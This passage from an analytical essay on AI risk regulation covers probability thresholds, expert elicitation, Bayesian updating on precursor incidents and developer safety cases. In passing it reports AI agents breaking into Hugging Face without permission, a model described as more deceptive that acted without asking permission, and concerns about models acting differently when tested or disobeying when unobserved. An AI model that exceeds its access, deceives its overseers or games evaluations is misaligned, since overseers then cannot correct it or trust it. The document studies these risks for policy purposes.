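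Raman and colleagues handle statistical uncertainty in a way that is useful for enforcement. Suppose the limit is 25 points and an uplift study finds a gain of 18, with a confidence interval from 8 to 28. They say that an overlap like this should lead to a larger study. If a regulator refused approval until the upper end of the interval fell below the limit, a developer that ran a small, careless study would only delay its own approval.

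### Training compute as a first filter

Testing every model this thoroughly would be slow and expensive, so a regulator can use the amount of computation used in training to help decide which models to test first. The EU's AI Act presumes that a general-purpose model trained with more than 10²⁵ operations poses systemic risk, and the developer must then evaluate the model, reduce serious risks, report serious incidents and keep the model secure. A 2023 US executive order set a reporting threshold of 10²⁶ operations, but the government rescinded it in January 2025.

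Koessler and colleagues think compute should only trigger scrutiny, never decide whether a model is released. Raman and colleagues would then run public benchmarks, which are quick and cheap, and reserve expert testing for models with worrying results. Missing a dangerous small model at the compute stage is much worse than flagging a harmless large one, which only leads to some unnecessary tests. The small model may escape examination entirely, and this is a growing concern because people can cheaply improve published models with extra training.

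### OpenAI's precautionary designations

OpenAI has used a capability threshold cautiously. Its Preparedness Framework sets a "High" and a "Critical" level of ability, each with required safeguards. In June 2025, as its models approached High in biology, it announced stronger protections. In February 2026, it released the first model that it treated as High in cybersecurity, a classification it made as a precaution.

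The clearest case is Astra, a model that OpenAI was still developing in the summer of 2026. OpenAI's *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* (2026), published on 7 August, said that, based on expert assessments and a few days of internal tests, the company "cannot rule out" that Astra is Critical in cybersecurity. A model is Critical if it can find unknown flaws in many well-protected systems and build working attacks on them without human help, or if it can devise and carry out new kinds of attack on well-protected targets given only a general goal. Help Net Security's *OpenAI locks down Astra over potential critical cyber capabilities* (2026) stressed that the assessment was preliminary and that OpenAI had not classified Astra as Critical. OpenAI nevertheless paused internal work on Astra that did not meet stricter security controls and began monitoring every use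 in which the model acted on its own.

On 1 September, 25 days after the first announcement, OpenAI's *Path to Astra* (2026) confirmed that the model was Critical. If the company had waited for that finding, development would have continued under weaker controls for more than three weeks. Like the regulator's choice of 60, the "cannot rule out" standard treats doubtful cases cautiously without requiring anyone to state a probability.

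OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026) cites two reasons for the delays: the early evidence about Astra and an incident in which the company's agents broke into Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. According to OpenAI's *Safety overview* (2026), the company released Astra on 3 September as its first Critical model, with stronger protections. Under the company's own policy, crossing the threshold required safeguards but did not bar the release.

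OpenAI's safeguards hindered legitimate users. The company at first restricted the most advanced cyber functions to a small group of testers. Axios' *OpenAI to limit access to Astra's most powerful cyber tools* (2026) reports that OpenAI acknowledged the limits would block some work by agencies and businesses fixing their own security weaknesses. OpenAI also warned that its monitoring might interrupt long tasks with no obvious connection to cybersecurity.

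OpenAI ran the tests, interpreted them and decided that its safeguards were good enough, so the case shows that a cautious trigger can work inside a company but is little evidence about enforcement from outside. Judging the safeguards also meant judging the probability of harm that remained. OpenAI concluded that they "sufficiently minimize the risk of severe harm". Its evidence included tests with jailbreaks, which are prompts designed to get round a model's refusals. Astra refused 91.5 per cent of forbidden requests in these tests, while the previous model refused 59 per cent. Astra has other protections too, but OpenAI gave no figure for the remaining risk. Raman and colleagues argued in 2025 that some thresholds should be applied as if there were no safeguards, because users could get round virtually all of them. Under that approach OpenAI would have had to withhold Astra or remove some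 of its abilities. A regulator that does take safeguards into account needs a second measurable limit, such as the share of attempts in which hired testers defeat them, and has to justify that number too.

### When the score and the risk come apart

The danger from a model can change while its test score stays the same, because the score doesn't reflect the attackers or society's defences. Suppose the number of groups attempting an epidemic rises from two a year to four, for reasons unrelated to AI. A model that raises each group's chance of success from 1 to 1.5 in 1,000 now adds 0.2 percentage points to the annual probability of an epidemic instead of 0.1. If there are still two groups, but laboratories and suppliers tighten their checks and halve every group's chance, the model adds only 0.05 points, and the threshold on its score is stricter than it needs to be.

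A regulator can deal with slow drift by revising the score periodically. Recording the 0.1 helps because it gives the regulator a reason to revise the score and lets a developer check whether the revision makes sense. Sudden drift is harder to handle, particularly for published models, which stay in circulation after the regulator has lowered the limit. Raman and colleagues also cite work in which several open models together outperformed a single specially trained one, which gives some support to Kasirzadeh's worry about attackers who combine models.

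Another option is a proxy closer to the harm. The Frontier Model Forum describes outcome-based thresholds, where a developer lists intolerable outcomes and the scenarios leading to them, then tests whether its model could "uniquely enable" one. This approach takes attackers into account, but the word "uniquely" brings back the dispute about baselines, because a model that only matches a dangerous competitor doesn't uniquely enable anything.

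### Training to the test

Developers may also learn to pass the test without making the model safer. Astra scored 100 per cent on ExploitBench, which tests a model's ability to turn known software flaws into working attacks. OpenAI worried that the model had seen some of the material in training, so it built a new test from 20 serious and more recently disclosed flaws in V8, the software that runs JavaScript in Google's Chrome browser. Astra still did far better than its predecessor and found two previously unknown flaws.

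Contamination of this sort inflates a score, so under a safety rule it errs on the side of caution. A developer that wants to stay below 50 has an incentive to lower its score. Besides testing half-heartedly, it could train away the skills that the test covers while leaving related ones intact, or submit a version that refuses to answer. Raman and colleagues recommend giving testers a version that they don't have to jailbreak, letting them add tools and further training, and covering many scenarios. A regulator could also keep its questions secret and change them regularly, but it would then have to show that 50 on the new test means the same as 50 on the old one. None of these measures fully solves the separate problem of models that behave differently when they detect a test.

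### The value judgement behind the score

A limit of 50 on a virology test involves a decision about how many expected deaths to accept for a given amount of useful work, even though it looks technical. Raman and colleagues accept that capability thresholds contain such decisions implicitly. Their 25-point line is an example, since it can correspond to 0.1 or 0.5 points of added probability, and nobody chose between the two.

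Koessler and colleagues reply that companies already make these choices whenever they release a model, and that writing down the acceptable risk first brings the choice into the open. It also gives a regulator a common measure for different dangers, without which a cyber threshold and a biological threshold might allow very different numbers of expected deaths without anyone noticing. To bring the choice into the open, the regulator would have to publish the 0.1, the analysts' three answers and the deduction of ten points alongside the limit of 50. Critics could then attack each step, and the regulator would find it hard to present the lowest of three guesses as a measurement. A legislature might find it easier to agree on the 50 alone, because its members could do so without saying how many deaths they are prepared to accept.

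## Estimating the probability with experts and models, and revising it

The three analysts behind the virology limit relied on private judgement, with no procedure to follow. Some researchers think a good procedure would turn such judgements into a probability that regulators could use directly. An assessor would split the catastrophe into steps, ask specialists about each step under rules that limit common errors, calculate the total probability with its uncertainty, and revise it as evidence comes in. Nuclear engineers already work this way because they also have to estimate the probability of accidents that have rarely or never happened.

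### How to ask experts for a probability

The procedure starts with a question precise enough that every expert interprets it the same way. TechTarget describes an MIT-led survey in which 272 experts judged that 18 of 24 categories of AI risk had more than a 10 per cent chance of causing a catastrophe within five years on current trends. The survey counted an event as catastrophic if it involved more than a million deaths, more than 100 billion dollars in losses, or comparable harm, so two experts could give the same answer while one was thinking of a financial collapse and the other of a pandemic. The survey's figures also don't show whether any model would comply with the example rule, because they cover total risk over five years and the rule limits the yearly risk that one model adds.

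The organisers then choose a panel. In *A Methodology for Quantitative AI Risk Modeling*, Murray, Barrett and colleagues (2025) at SaferAI, a non-profit that studies AI risk management, look for people who know both AI and the relevant danger, a combination they describe as rare. Koessler and colleagues suggest giving each stage of an attack to a different assessor, so that one person estimates how much a model helps with acquiring a pathogen and another how much it helps with releasing it. This makes it harder for any one assessor to steer the total below a limit. However, assessors who never discuss their estimates may picture different attacks, and their combined answers may not describe any attack that could really happen.

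Each expert first answers alone, which stops a confident or senior colleague from pulling the group towards one figure. SaferAI's researchers use a procedure called IDEA, for "investigate, discuss, estimate, aggregate". For every quantity, experts give a best guess, the lowest and highest plausible values, and how confident they are that the true value lies in that range. Letting experts state their own confidence is meant to reduce overconfidence.

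The experts then see one another's figures and reasons, discuss them, and revise their own answers in private. An expert who has trained laboratory staff might point out that beginners nearly always fail at a certain step, and the others can take that into account. Repeated private estimates with feedback in between are the core of the Delphi method, which researchers at RAND developed in the 1950s. The traditional version keeps the participants anonymous, while SaferAI's brings them together for a discussion led by experienced forecasters.

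The organisers still have to combine the experts' answers, and the method they use can determine whether a model complies. Suppose three experts estimate that a model adds 0.02, 0.08 and 0.5 percentage points to the yearly probability of an epidemic. The average is 0.2, which breaks the example rule. The median is 0.08 and the geometric mean, which averages the logarithms, is 0.09, so both comply. A regulator would have to choose the formula before seeing any estimates.

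The mathematician Roger Cooke developed a method that weights experts by their performance on test questions. Each expert also answers perhaps ten questions whose answers the organisers know or will know soon. For the example rule, they might ask how many novices completed a task in an unpublished laboratory study. The expert gives a median and a 90 per cent range for each question, and about one answer in ten should fall outside a well-calibrated expert's ranges. If six fall outside, the expert gets almost no weight, because a well-calibrated expert would do that badly only about once in 7,000 tries. The method also rewards narrow ranges, since otherwise an expert could do well by making every range very wide.

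If the expert who said 0.5 performed badly on the test questions and received a weight of 10 per cent, with 45 per cent for each of the others, the weighted average would be 0.095 and the model would pass. SaferAI's researchers give every expert equal weight. Weighting is only as good as the test questions, and the dispute about the record of past forecasts is partly about whether skill at answering them carries over to AI catastrophes.

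### Splitting the epidemic into factors

Few people have a basis for answering "How much does this model raise the yearly probability of an epidemic?", so assessors split the question into parts that a specialist could reasonably estimate. Murray and colleagues start with the familiar factors of attempts, success and harm, then divide the chance of success into the steps an attacker must complete.

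For the example rule, suppose an attacker must obtain a virus, grow it and release it effectively, and has a 10 per cent chance of managing each step once the previous one has worked. The chance of completing all three is 0.1 × 0.1 × 0.1, or 1 in 1,000. A model that doubles the chance of growing the virus raises the total to 2 in 1,000, an increase of 0.1 percentage points per attempt. With two attempts a year, half of them using the model:

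*2 attempts × ½ using the model × 0.1 percentage points = 0.1 percentage points a year*

The model is exactly at the limit. The split lets each factor be estimated from its own evidence, such as intelligence files, usage records or laboratory studies. Murray and colleagues cite Righetti and Halstead, who estimated how much the probability of an epidemic started by a lone terrorist would rise if AI enabled a further 10 per cent of science and engineering undergraduates to synthesise a virus as complex as influenza.

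Splitting an estimate into more steps can make it less accurate. Specialists may know roughly how often a whole operation succeeds without knowing how it succeeds, and a detailed list of steps can leave out routes that their overall judgement would include. The SaferAI researchers stop splitting when it would add more error than it removes. Their formula could include a "leak" term for unlisted routes, but they set it to zero for simplicity.

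Each factor is also uncertain. Suppose the 90 per cent range for each runs from a third of the estimate to three times the estimate, that the errors are independent, and that they follow a lognormal distribution, meaning that the logarithms are normally distributed. Independent errors partly cancel, so the range for the product is narrower than 3 × 3 × 3 = 27-fold. On a logarithmic scale, three independent errors of equal size combine to √3 times one of them, which gives:

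*e^(√3 × ln 3) ≈ 6.7*

The 90 per cent range runs from about 0.015 points (0.1 ÷ 6.7) to about 0.67 points (0.1 × 6.7). The share of attempts that use the model can't exceed 100 per cent, and capping it there lowers the upper end to just under 0.6 points.

With uncertainty of this size, a model with a central estimate below 0.015 points clearly passes and one above 0.67 clearly fails. Between those values, the verdict depends on whether the law compares the limit with the median, the mean or an upper bound. Even if a perfect laboratory study removed all uncertainty about how much the model raises the chance of success, the other two factors would still leave a range of 4.7-fold either way, from 0.02 to 0.47 points.

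Assuming that the errors are independent is also generous, because an assessor who underestimates how useful the model is will probably underestimate both how many attackers use it and how much it helps them. If all three errors always went the same way, the estimate could be off by the full 27-fold in either direction, giving a range from 0.004 to 2.7 points. Murray and colleagues accept that more people will probably attempt an attack when its chance of success rises, but they don't model this link. It determined the result in the earlier illustration, where the model failed only if it drew in a third group.

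### From a tolerated risk to measurable indicators

SaferAI proposed a way to use such estimates in regulation before it made its calculations. In *A Frontier AI Risk Management Framework*, Campos, Papadatos and colleagues (2025) begin with a risk tolerance, their name for a probability threshold. They think regulators should ideally set it through a democratic process. Experts and risk models then translate the tolerance into two kinds of measurable quantity. Key risk indicators, such as a model's score on a hacking test, are proxies for the danger. Key control indicators, such as how often users get round the model's refusals, measure how well the protections work.

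Any two of the tolerance, the danger score and the required level of protection determine the third. Suppose a panel judges that a model with a certain virology score would add 0.3 points a year without safeguards. To stay within 0.1, the safeguards would have to remove two thirds of the added risk. If a model with a lower score would add 0.15 points, they would have to remove one third. Campos and colleagues say a developer that can't reach the required level of protection must put development on hold.

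In an example they invented, a model that solves 60 per cent of Cybench, a set of hacking exercises, requires a certain level of security to keep the chance of 500 million dollars in damage below 1 per cent a year. They concede in a footnote that such a link is hard to establish with current methods. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (2025) uses the same terms to assess developers' published policies. It asks developers to show through risk modelling why reaching a protection target would keep the remaining risk within the tolerance.

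Campos and colleagues also let a developer divide the tolerance among dangers. A company that concentrates on coding might assign most of it to cyberattacks and little to biological risks. This makes sense inside a company, but a regulator applying the example rule would not let a developer use part of its cyberattack allowance for epidemics.

### What SaferAI's cyber models found

In *Toward Quantitative Modeling of Cybersecurity Risks Due to AI Misuse*, Murray, Quarks and colleagues (2025) estimated the risk from AI misuse for nine kinds of cyberattack, from phishing by amateurs to espionage by the most capable states. For each kind, they multiplied the number of attackers, the attempts per attacker per year, the chance of success and the damage per success. They first estimated a baseline without useful AI from incident reports and official statistics, and had a specialist check it. In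 a small trial of this kind of check, SaferAI gave a reviewer twelve probabilities, three of which it had falsified, and the reviewer objected to all three falsified ones.

To estimate the effect of AI, the researchers asked the panel what each factor would be if attackers had a model that could solve every test task up to a given difficulty. The tasks came from Cybench and from BountyBench, which uses real software flaws. This would suit a regulator, because the panel does its work once and a new model then only needs a test score. But every model that can solve the hardest task gets the same estimate, however much more capable it is.

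The researchers approached 43 security specialists, and nine agreed to take part. Each gave about 50 estimates, with reasons, in each of two rounds for one scenario, ransomware attacks on small companies. This took too long to repeat for the other eight scenarios, so the researchers instructed an AI model, Claude Sonnet 4.5, to answer as five different security experts, and a human specialist looked for implausible answers. A computer simulation then repeatedly drew values from one expert's ranges at a time to produce a distribution of yearly damage.

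With the best AI available in October 2025, expected damage was above the baseline in seven of the nine scenarios, and it rose most for amateur phishing. It was higher still with a hypothetical model that could solve all the test tasks. No single factor explained the increases across the scenarios.

In two scenarios, state espionage and ransomware attacks on large companies, expected damage fell below the baseline. The simulated experts predicted that current AI tools might slow skilled attackers down or mislead them. But the researchers also found that the simulated experts often gave narrower and more symmetrical ranges than the baseline had, which lowered the average even where they predicted little change. If a regulator used these figures to enforce a limit on added risk, a model could pass partly because of the shape of these ranges.

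The human experts disagreed much more about the number of attackers and the damage than about probabilities, and their disagreement about those two quantities grew as the hypothetical AI became more capable. One expert gave a figure that was a third of the baseline, which would imply that AI made attackers less effective. Another gave the same answer for every level of AI ability. The researchers also checked whether experts who were far from the group's average gave wider ranges, as they should if they took the others' views seriously. The correlation between distance from the average and width of range averaged 0.38 and ranged from 0.08 to 0.8.

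In the ransomware scenario, the simulated experts' probabilities were within 6 per cent of the human experts' on average, but their values for some quantities were up to 70 per cent lower. These gaps multiplied, so the two groups' estimates of the increase in total risk could differ by more than a factor of ten. If a regulator set a limit between the two estimates, a model would pass with simulated experts and fail with human ones.

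The models also leave out improved defences, which makes the risk look higher, and they assume that attackers have full access to the AI despite any safeguards. The researchers advise against using the exact numbers for decisions, though they think the results can help set priorities. Their best argument for publishing numbers is that critics can then see which estimate they disagree with. Here the disagreement is mostly about the number of attackers and the damage they will do. The example rule fixes the size of the harm but still includes the number of attackers as a factor.

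### Bands instead of exact figures

Assessors can also use broad bands instead of exact probabilities. Wisakanto, Rogero and colleagues (2025) adapt a technique that engineers use for nuclear plants and spacecraft in *Adapting Probabilistic Risk Assessment for AI*. Traditional probabilistic risk assessment calculates the chance of an accident from the failure rates of valves, pumps and other parts. Nobody can divide a large AI model into parts with known failure rates, and a model can also fail in ways its designers never listed. Wisakanto and colleagues therefore ask assessors to place both likelihood and severity in bands, typically an order of magnitude wide.

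The assessment covers a model's abilities and knowledge, what it can access and what it could harm. Assessors imagine each ability in turn at its highest plausible level, with everything else unchanged, and ask what new damage would become possible. They trace routes forwards from the ability to the harm and backwards from the harm to the events that would have to precede it, recording their assumptions at every step. Working backwards could reveal a route that the three-step epidemic calculation omits, such as a model helping an attacker deceive a laboratory's suppliers.

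Wisakanto and colleagues deliberately choose breadth over precision, preferring "a mediocre answer to the right question" to an excellent answer to the wrong one. That is reasonable for deciding what to investigate. In enforcement, broad bands remove some false precision but don't settle the hard cases. If one band runs from 0.01 to 0.1 points and the next from 0.1 to 1 point, the example rule's limit falls on the boundary between them. The estimate of 0.1 has a range from 0.015 to 0.67, which covers most of both bands. The assessor still has to pick one, and that choice decides whether the developer may release the model.

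### Learning from near misses

Murray and colleagues argue that numerical estimates are easier to correct than words such as "significant". If a model of cybercrime predicts a tenfold rise in damage and the yearly figures hardly change, researchers know the model is flawed. Epidemics that kill over 100,000 people are far too rare for this check. Assessors can instead look at precursors, lesser incidents that could have led to a catastrophe. Koessler and colleagues recommend collecting data on near misses and small-scale harm for this reason.

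Under the example rule, a precursor might be someone growing a dangerous virus with the model's help, with police intervening before the virus is released. Suppose assessors expect 0.5 precursors a year because of a model, and think that 1 in 1,000 would end in a catastrophe. The model then adds about 0.05 percentage points to the annual probability of catastrophe, which is half the limit.

Bayes' rule shows how far new incidents should change the estimate. The assessors can describe their uncertainty about the yearly rate with a gamma distribution, which has two parameters, a shape and a rate. Its mean is the shape divided by the rate. A shape of 1 and a rate of 2 give a mean of 0.5 and carry about as much weight as having seen one precursor in two years. If precursors occur independently at a steady rate, the assessors update by adding the number of new incidents to the shape and the number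 of years observed to the rate. After three precursors in one year:

*(1 + 3) ÷ (2 + 1) ≈ 1.33 precursors a year*

At 1 in 1,000, the added probability rises from 0.05 to 0.13 points and crosses the limit. If the 1 in 1,000 is taken as certain, the chance that the true figure exceeds the limit rises from 14 to 65 per cent, so the regulator would have changed its verdict without waiting for an epidemic.

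The result depends on how sure the assessors were beforehand. A shape of 10 and a rate of 20 also give a mean of 0.5, but they count as much as having observed ten precursors in twenty years. The same three incidents then raise the estimate only to 0.62 precursors a year, or 0.06 points, and the model still complies. Assessors chosen by the developer would have a reason to express great confidence in a low rate.

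The incidents also provide almost no evidence about the 1 in 1,000 figure, since we would expect three precursors to end safely whether the true figure is 1 in 300 or 1 in 3,000. With 1.33 precursors a year, 1 in 300 gives 0.44 points and 1 in 3,000 gives 0.04. Updating therefore improves the part of the estimate that concerns frequent events, but the rest still depends on judgement. To prevent disputes after an incident, a regulator could record the starting distribution and the conversion figure before release.

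A new model has no incident record, so its starting distribution has to come from the expert panel or from an earlier model's record. That record becomes less informative as abilities change.

### Whether the 2026 agent incidents count

The break-in at Hugging Face by OpenAI's agents involved no pathogen and no human attacker trying to start an epidemic, so it should not change the estimate under the example rule. It is more relevant to a limit on the probability that AI systems escape their developer's control and cause mass harm. Entering an outside organisation's systems without permission would be an early step on many routes to that outcome.

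A developer could object that agents in its own laboratory may have tools, instructions and permissions that no customer will get, so their behaviour shows little about a released product. That objection has some force if the limit covers only release, but much less if the limit also covers development. Campos and colleagues think it should cover both, because a loss of control could happen during training. The same incident could then count against the developer's internal work without counting equally against every product it sells.

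The regulator would also have to decide how many precursors the break-in counts as. With the same starting distribution and the same 1 in 1,000 chance of loss of control, one incident in a year raises the estimate from 0.05 to 0.07 points, while counting ten agents separately raises it to 0.37. Counting the break-in as one incident is more defensible when the agents share a model, a task and a weakness, because the calculation assumes independent incidents. Coordination among agents could make an incident more dangerous, but the regulator could reflect this by giving that incident a higher chance of ending in catastrophe, say 1 in 100, instead of counting it more than once.

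If every reported incident raises a developer's estimated risk, a company that investigates thoroughly and publishes what it finds will look riskier than one that does neither. Mandatory reporting would reduce the less open company's advantage, but only if the regulator could find incidents that a company had failed to report.

### How revision can loosen a limit

The same arithmetic helps the developer when nothing happens. After the year with three precursors, one quiet year lowers the estimate to 0.1 points and a second lowers it to 0.08, so the model complies again. This would make sense if people had been using the model throughout. If the regulator had withdrawn it, the quiet years should not count, because they would show only that an unavailable model caused no incidents.

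Poor detection has a similar effect. With the same starting rate of 0.5 precursors a year, three years without a reported incident lower the estimate to 0.02 points if the authorities detect every precursor. If they detect only half, each year without a report should count as half a year, and the estimate falls only to 0.03 points. Correcting for detection also guards against false alarms. When a new reporting duty takes effect, reports may jump even though the danger has not changed, and a regulator that ignored this would tighten its controls unnecessarily.

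Some loosening is justified, for instance when laboratories and suppliers have tightened their checks. But each review also gives companies another chance to press for favourable assumptions. A developer whose model is just above the limit has a strong reason to fund research into why the estimate is too high, and there may be nobody with comparable money looking for reasons it is too low.

As a safeguard, a regulator could tighten restrictions as soon as new precursors appear, but require several years of use, with independent checks on how well precursors are detected, before accepting a lower estimate and loosening them. The public would lose some benefits when the danger really has fallen, and would lose more if better models are arriving every few months.

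The law could also have assessors update the estimate at fixed dates and after serious incidents, but allow only the legislature to change the 0.1 limit. If the regulator could raise the limit whenever an important model exceeded it, developers would have little reason to take the limit seriously.

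## Making developers carry the burden of uncertainty

An estimate that runs from 0.015 to 0.67 percentage points can't show whether a model complies with a limit of 0.1, however carefully experts produced it. But a legislature can decide in advance who loses when the evidence is inconclusive. If the developer has to show that the probability is below the limit, and inconclusive evidence counts as failure, the regulator only has to judge whether the developer's evidence is good enough, without measuring the probability itself.

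*Affirmative safety* (Wasil, Clymer and colleagues, 2024) turns this idea into a scheme for advanced AI. A regulator lists the catastrophes it is worried about and sets a probability limit for each, and developers must present evidence that their activities stay below it. The paper's illustrative limits include 1 in 100,000 for a major security threat from AI-enabled biological weapons and 1 in 1,000 for an economic shock. It doesn't give a time period for these limits. If the first is yearly, it is 100 times stricter than the example rule. The paper also treats poor understanding of a system as a source of risk. It quotes the physicist Richard Feynman on the space shuttle Challenger, which broke apart in 1986 after engineers had seen unexpected erosion on earlier flights. Feynman wrote that the absence of a catastrophe on those flights was no guarantee for the next one, unless the engineers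 completely understood the danger.

*Managing extreme AI risks amid rapid progress* (Bengio, Hinton and colleagues, 2023) gives several reasons for placing the burden on developers. Testers can sometimes demonstrate a dangerous ability but can't reliably rule one out, because a model that fails a test may succeed in a slightly different setting. Developers know their own systems well, while governments may be slow to build the expertise to find the dangers themselves. Bengio and colleagues also think the arrangement can win support from people who disagree about how powerful AI will become. A developer can more easily show that a model is safe when the model can't do much, so someone who expects AI to stay limited should expect few models to be refused.

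Miotti and Wasil (2023) argue in *Taking control* that company policies based on capability tests misplace the burden of proof, because a company may keep scaling up until a danger appears. They would prohibit development above a certain amount of training compute unless the developer has affirmative evidence of safety.

### Median, mean or upper bound

Wasil and colleagues want risks "below" the limits and Bengio and colleagues want them "within" the limits. Neither phrase settles which figure a regulator should compare with the limit when the estimate is a range. Suppose a model's estimated contribution to the yearly probability of an epidemic has a median of 0.05 points and the same 6.7-fold uncertainty as before, so that the 90 per cent range runs from about 0.007 to 0.34. On the earlier assumption of a lognormal distribution, the mean is:

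*median × e^(σ²/2), where σ = ln 6.7 ÷ 1.645 ≈ 1.16*

That comes to about 0.098 points. The table gives the verdict for each choice.

| Figure compared with the limit of 0.1 | Value for this model | Verdict | Highest median that would pass |
|---|---|---|---|
| Median | 0.05 | passes | 0.1 |
| Mean | 0.098 | barely passes | 0.051 |
| 95th percentile | 0.34 | fails | 0.015 |
| 99th percentile | 0.74 | fails | 0.007 |

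If the regulator uses the median, the width of the range does not affect the verdict, so the developer carries no burden of uncertainty. The developer has no reason to pay for a better study unless it expects the study to lower the median.

The mean is the natural choice for a legislature that cares about expected deaths. A mean of 0.098 points is at least 98 expected deaths a year, while reading the median the same way would give 50. The mean also rises with uncertainty, even if the median stays the same. If the errors in the three factors all went the same way, the uncertainty would be 27-fold and the mean about 0.37 points, so the model would fail.

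With an upper bound at the 95th percentile, the regulator approves a model only if it is 95 per cent sure that the model complies. The model in the table has about a 73 per cent chance of complying and still fails. In the three-step illustration, where an attacker has a 10 per cent chance of growing the virus, a median of 0.05 points means the model raises this chance to 15 per cent. To pass, the model needs a median of 0.015 points, which allows a rise only to 11.5 per cent. A laboratory study would need thousands of participants to distinguish that rise from no effect.

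The developer can also try to narrow the range. With a median of 0.05, the model passes if the uncertainty falls to twofold. But even a perfect study of how much the model helps attackers would leave the number of attempts and the share that use the model uncertain, and the upper bound would be about 0.24. Since the government knows more than the developer about attackers, a legislature could let it set both values for all developers, so that each developer is responsible only for the uncertainty about its own model. If that uncertainty is threefold, the upper bound is 0.15 and the model still fails, but the developer can work to reduce that uncertainty.

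A regulator can also be much stricter than it intends. Suppose it wants 95 per cent confidence and multiplies the 95th percentiles of the three factors. The result is 27 times the median, or 1.35 points. If the errors are independent, there is only about a 0.2 per cent chance that the true value is higher, so the regulator is requiring about 99.8 per cent confidence.

If the limit applies to the upper bound, a biased developer can meet it by claiming a narrow range, even without a low central estimate. The regulator would therefore need the ranges to come from a panel that the developer did not choose, perhaps with the experts' judgments weighted by Cooke's method.

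### Safety cases and how far to trust them

Developers would probably present their evidence as a safety case. *Clear, Compelling Arguments* (Feakins, Habli and Morgan, 2026) describes this as a structured, defensible argument that a system is acceptably safe to deploy in a given context. A case for a model that only answers questions therefore wouldn't cover the same model with access to a laboratory's ordering system. Six industries in the UK use safety cases. *Safety cases for frontier AI* (Buhl et al., 2024) takes "safe enough" to mean that a system doesn't pose unacceptable risk, so a safety case depends on somebody having decided what risk is acceptable.

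*Safety Cases* (Clymer, Gabrieli and colleagues, 2024) defines a safety case as an argument that the chance of a catastrophe during a stated period of use is below a limit, for example 0.1 per cent. The developer first describes the model together with its safeguards, staff and users. It then names the outcomes it must rule out, such as someone building a weapon of mass destruction with the model's help, and justifies its assumptions, such as that nobody can steal the weights. Finally, it divides the system into parts and assesses what the parts could do alone and together.

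There are four ways to argue that an outcome won't happen. The developer can say that the model lacks the ability, that controls such as monitoring would stop it, that it reliably behaves as intended, or, for much more powerful systems, that trustworthy AI advisers judge it safe. Clymer and colleagues expect developers to start with inability, and that argument alone has six parts:

- A red team has found the strategies that could lead to the catastrophe.
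- It has designed tasks that a model must be able to do to carry them out.
- The model fails these tasks even after training on them.
- That training reliably brings out what the model can do.
- The model will stay incapable for as long as it is in use.
- The red team is about as good at finding strategies as real attackers would be.

Clymer and colleagues would let assessors attach a probability to each claim and combine them. Suppose, with invented numbers, that assessors are 95 per cent confident in each of the six and that the claims are independent. The chance that all six hold is 0.95⁶, or about 74 per cent. If the model adds 0.01 points when the argument is sound and 1 point when it isn't, the mean is:

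*0.74 × 0.01 + 0.26 × 1 ≈ 0.27 points*

The model fails the example rule by a wide margin, although the argument, if sound, puts the risk at a tenth of the limit. It would pass only if the assessors were more than 98 per cent confident in every claim. The claims are probably related, since a weak red team would make several of them false at once. If they always held or failed together, there would be a 95 per cent chance that the argument was sound, the mean would be 0.06 points, and the model would pass. The result therefore depends on how the claims are related and on the figure of 1 point, which is a guess about the risk if the developer is wrong. A regulator that read only the conclusion of the safety case would miss both.

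### OpenAI's proposals in 2026

OpenAI adopted some of this language after its agents broke into Hugging Face. Its *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training*, published on 28 September 2026, argued that developers should have to produce structured safety documentation before continuing any frontier training run that uses reinforcement learning, in which a model learns from rewards. Ideally the documents would be full safety cases, which OpenAI called an "aspirational north star". It acknowledged that developers would struggle to match the rigour of safety cases in aviation or nuclear power, because new complexity emerges at each level of ability.

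According to IT之家's *OpenAI 提出前沿 AI 训练安全指导原则*, a Chinese news report on the guidelines, several senior managers review each safety case, and any one of them can veto the run. The managers in charge of a run answer for its safety case in their performance reviews. If nobody acknowledges a high-priority safety alert within a set time, the run should pause automatically. The pause is a small example of the rule that doubt counts against the developer, because no one has to show that the alert was genuine.

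OpenAI wrote in *Managing frontier AI risk* (2026) that it had introduced safety cases by 18 November, and gave GPT-6.1 Astra as an example of a model it had held back. Zvi Mowshowitz's blog post *Astra 6.1 Pulled As Insufficiently Aligned* quotes a Wall Street Journal report that this model was more deceptive than its predecessor and went ahead with tasks without asking permission. OpenAI therefore had evidence of a problem, and its decision shows less about what it would do with a model whose results were inconclusive.

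On 30 November, OpenAI's *People must remain in control of the future* proposed two industry-wide principles. There should be limits on how intelligent AI becomes relative to people, though these can change over time, and progress beyond successive capability thresholds "should require demonstrating that sufficient safeguards are in place". The thresholds would rest partly on perplexity, a measure of how well a model predicts text, which OpenAI calls its closest approximation of a model's IQ. To pass the first threshold, a developer would have to show that people can monitor the model, meaning they can reliably detect unsafe behaviour from its reasoning and actions.

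This puts the burden on developers without using a probability. Like other capability thresholds, it doesn't account for the attackers, and "sufficient" has no definition yet. OpenAI concedes that interpreting the standards will take judgement, but it doesn't name anyone outside the company to exercise that judgement or set a penalty for a developer that goes ahead anyway. The company wanted the government's testing body, CAISI, to evaluate the most capable models and recommend safeguards, but "not to approve or block deployments", according to a 2026 blueprint for federal law that Mowshowitz reproduces in part in *OpenAI Offers A New Policy Blueprint*. If nobody outside the company can block a deployment, a developer that fails to demonstrate safety loses nothing except perhaps its reputation.

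### Whether anyone could pass

A requirement that no developer can meet is in effect a ban, and several supporters of this approach come close to admitting that developers of powerful models may be unable to meet its requirement. Miotti and Wasil write that "in practice, AI experts do not know how to show affirmative safety". Clymer and colleagues rated sixteen kinds of safety argument on how practical they are, how much confidence they could give and whether they would work for very powerful models, and none got full marks on all three.

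Wasil and colleagues describe three kinds of evidence that a regulator might accept, much of which wasn't available in 2024. Developers can show that a model's outputs are safe over many varied inputs, but this evidence is weak if the model can tell when it is being tested. Regulators could also ask for evidence about the model's internal workings. In one test that Wasil and colleagues propose, researchers would receive perhaps 100 models that behave identically, an unknown number of which have learned to disobey when nobody is watching, and would have to identify those using tools for examining the models' internals. Wasil and colleagues knew of no case where such tools had meaningfully strengthened an argument for safety. The third kind of evidence is a mathematical guarantee built into the training process, and few such guarantees existed for frontier models. Even with all three kinds,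 a regulator would need a way to turn the evidence into a probability like 1 in 100,000.

If no developer can show that its model is below the threshold, the law acts as a ban whatever number it sets. A developer that can't show its model is below 0.1 points probably can't show that it is below 0.3 either, so the legislature might as well have debated a ban openly.

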